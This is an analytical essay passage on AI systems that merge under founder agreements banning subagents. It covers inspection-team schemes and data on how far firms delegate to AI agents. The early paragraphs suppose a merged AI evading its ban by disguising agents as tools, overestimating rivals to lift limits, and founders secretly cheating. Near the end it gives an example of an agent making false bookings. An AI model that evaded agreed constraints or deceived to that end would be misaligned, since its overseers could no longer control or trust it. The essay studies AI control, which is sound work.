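Founders might write the restriction into the merger because they distrust each other. The restriction would protect their agreement from systems that still favour the founder that used to run them.

If the founders transfer everything they have to the new AI, as in Dai's design, one check at the start is enough, because none of them keeps its own resources and so none can gain by cheating. But the rule against subagents may later put the merged AI at a disadvantage. If the founders wrote it as a policy that serves the compromise goal, the AI will drop it as soon as subagents seem to serve that goal better. If they wrote it as an absolute ban, the AI will keep it even while a rival overtakes it. They could let the ban lapse on some condition, such as a rival reaching half the AI's size, but the AI would then have a reason to overestimate its rivals.

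Even an absolute ban leaves room for evasion. A merged AI that wants to grow faster will look for systems that meet the founders' definition of a tool but do the work of an agent. For example, it might pass off a local agent as a conditional plan. The founders would need a definition that the AI could not get around, even though it is probably cleverer than they are.

If the founders retain some resources, they have to keep checking. Shulman proposed a way for two states that distrust each other to do this under a treaty restricting a dangerous technology. Each state supplies copies of a software mind it trusts, and the copies form joint inspection teams. They run inside open-source software that protects them from tampering. All the inspectors see the same sensor feeds, and any of them can alert the outside world. Their messages are short and public so that nobody can hide a code in them.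 The states regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved version, so a country can let them in without fearing that they will leave with its secrets.

Founders could use such teams to inspect a merged AI's delegates. The inspectors would be agents themselves, so the agreement would need an exception for them. Their job would probably be harder than inspecting weapons, because a tool and a subagent can run on the same computers and return the same answers for months. To tell the two apart, the inspectors would need something like the causal test for agency.

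Outside competition could weaken the agreement too. Suppose a founder gains 5 units by secretly giving one of its old systems a goal, and loses 100 if the inspectors find out. A 5% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If a fast-growing rival appears and the speed gained by cheating becomes worth 60 units, deterrence requires a 60% chance of detection, so inspections that used to be adequate may no longer be.

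### What human firms have chosen so far

In 2025 and 2026, human firms and their customers mostly chose to leave more to AI. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling back somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, so it probably reflected users' trust and ambition as well as the models' ability.

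New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it works. Across Anthropic's public programming interface, which businesses use to build their own products, 73% of agents' actions still appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share was lower for complex work than for simple work.

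Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to build it. These users delegate small goals, since they state an outcome and let the agent decide most of how to reach it.

The trend isn't entirely one-way. In its 2025 Economic Index, Anthropic classified 77% of business uses of its API as automation, compared with about half of the uses of its chatbot. The marketing news site PPC Land reported that automation had fallen sharply in the business data by February 2026, and attributed the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. Collaborative use of the chatbot rose from 52% to 53% of conversations.

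Consumers have adopted agents quickly. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presented a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Bell (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects the agent to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps.

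OpenAI followed in late September 2026 with Dots. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and keeps working towards its user's goals after the user has left, but it asks for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). The cost of computing seems to have been the main obstacle to wider use. OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, instead of $100, after it made its models more efficient and began sending some tasks to cheaper ones (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

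Genewein and colleagues see an economic reason for such changes. Human feedback is slow and expensive, so developers have an incentive to rely on it less. They accept that a highly capable AI need not be an agent, and they list current proposals for non-agentic or less agentic systems: oracles, LawZero's Scientist AI, and "myopic" systems that optimise only for immediate rewards. But they expect the systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous agents.

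All this is decent evidence about what human firms will do, but weak evidence about a merged AI. A firm that rejects agents usually has to put a slow human in the loop. A merged AI has a fast orchestrator instead, so even without subagents it already has most of the speed that firms gain by removing the human.

Firms also don't bear all the harm from divergence. If a personal agent floods shops with false bookings to get its user a table, the shops bear most of the harm. Suppose firms in the growth example bear only a quarter of the harm their agents cause. They would keep using agents until the total harm reached about 3.6% every period, four times the level at which agents stop being worthwhile overall. A merged AI without rivals can't shift harm onto others, because any harm that matters to its goal counts against it, whoever suffers it. A merged AI with rivals might not care what its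 subagents do to them, and it would then choose more like a firm.
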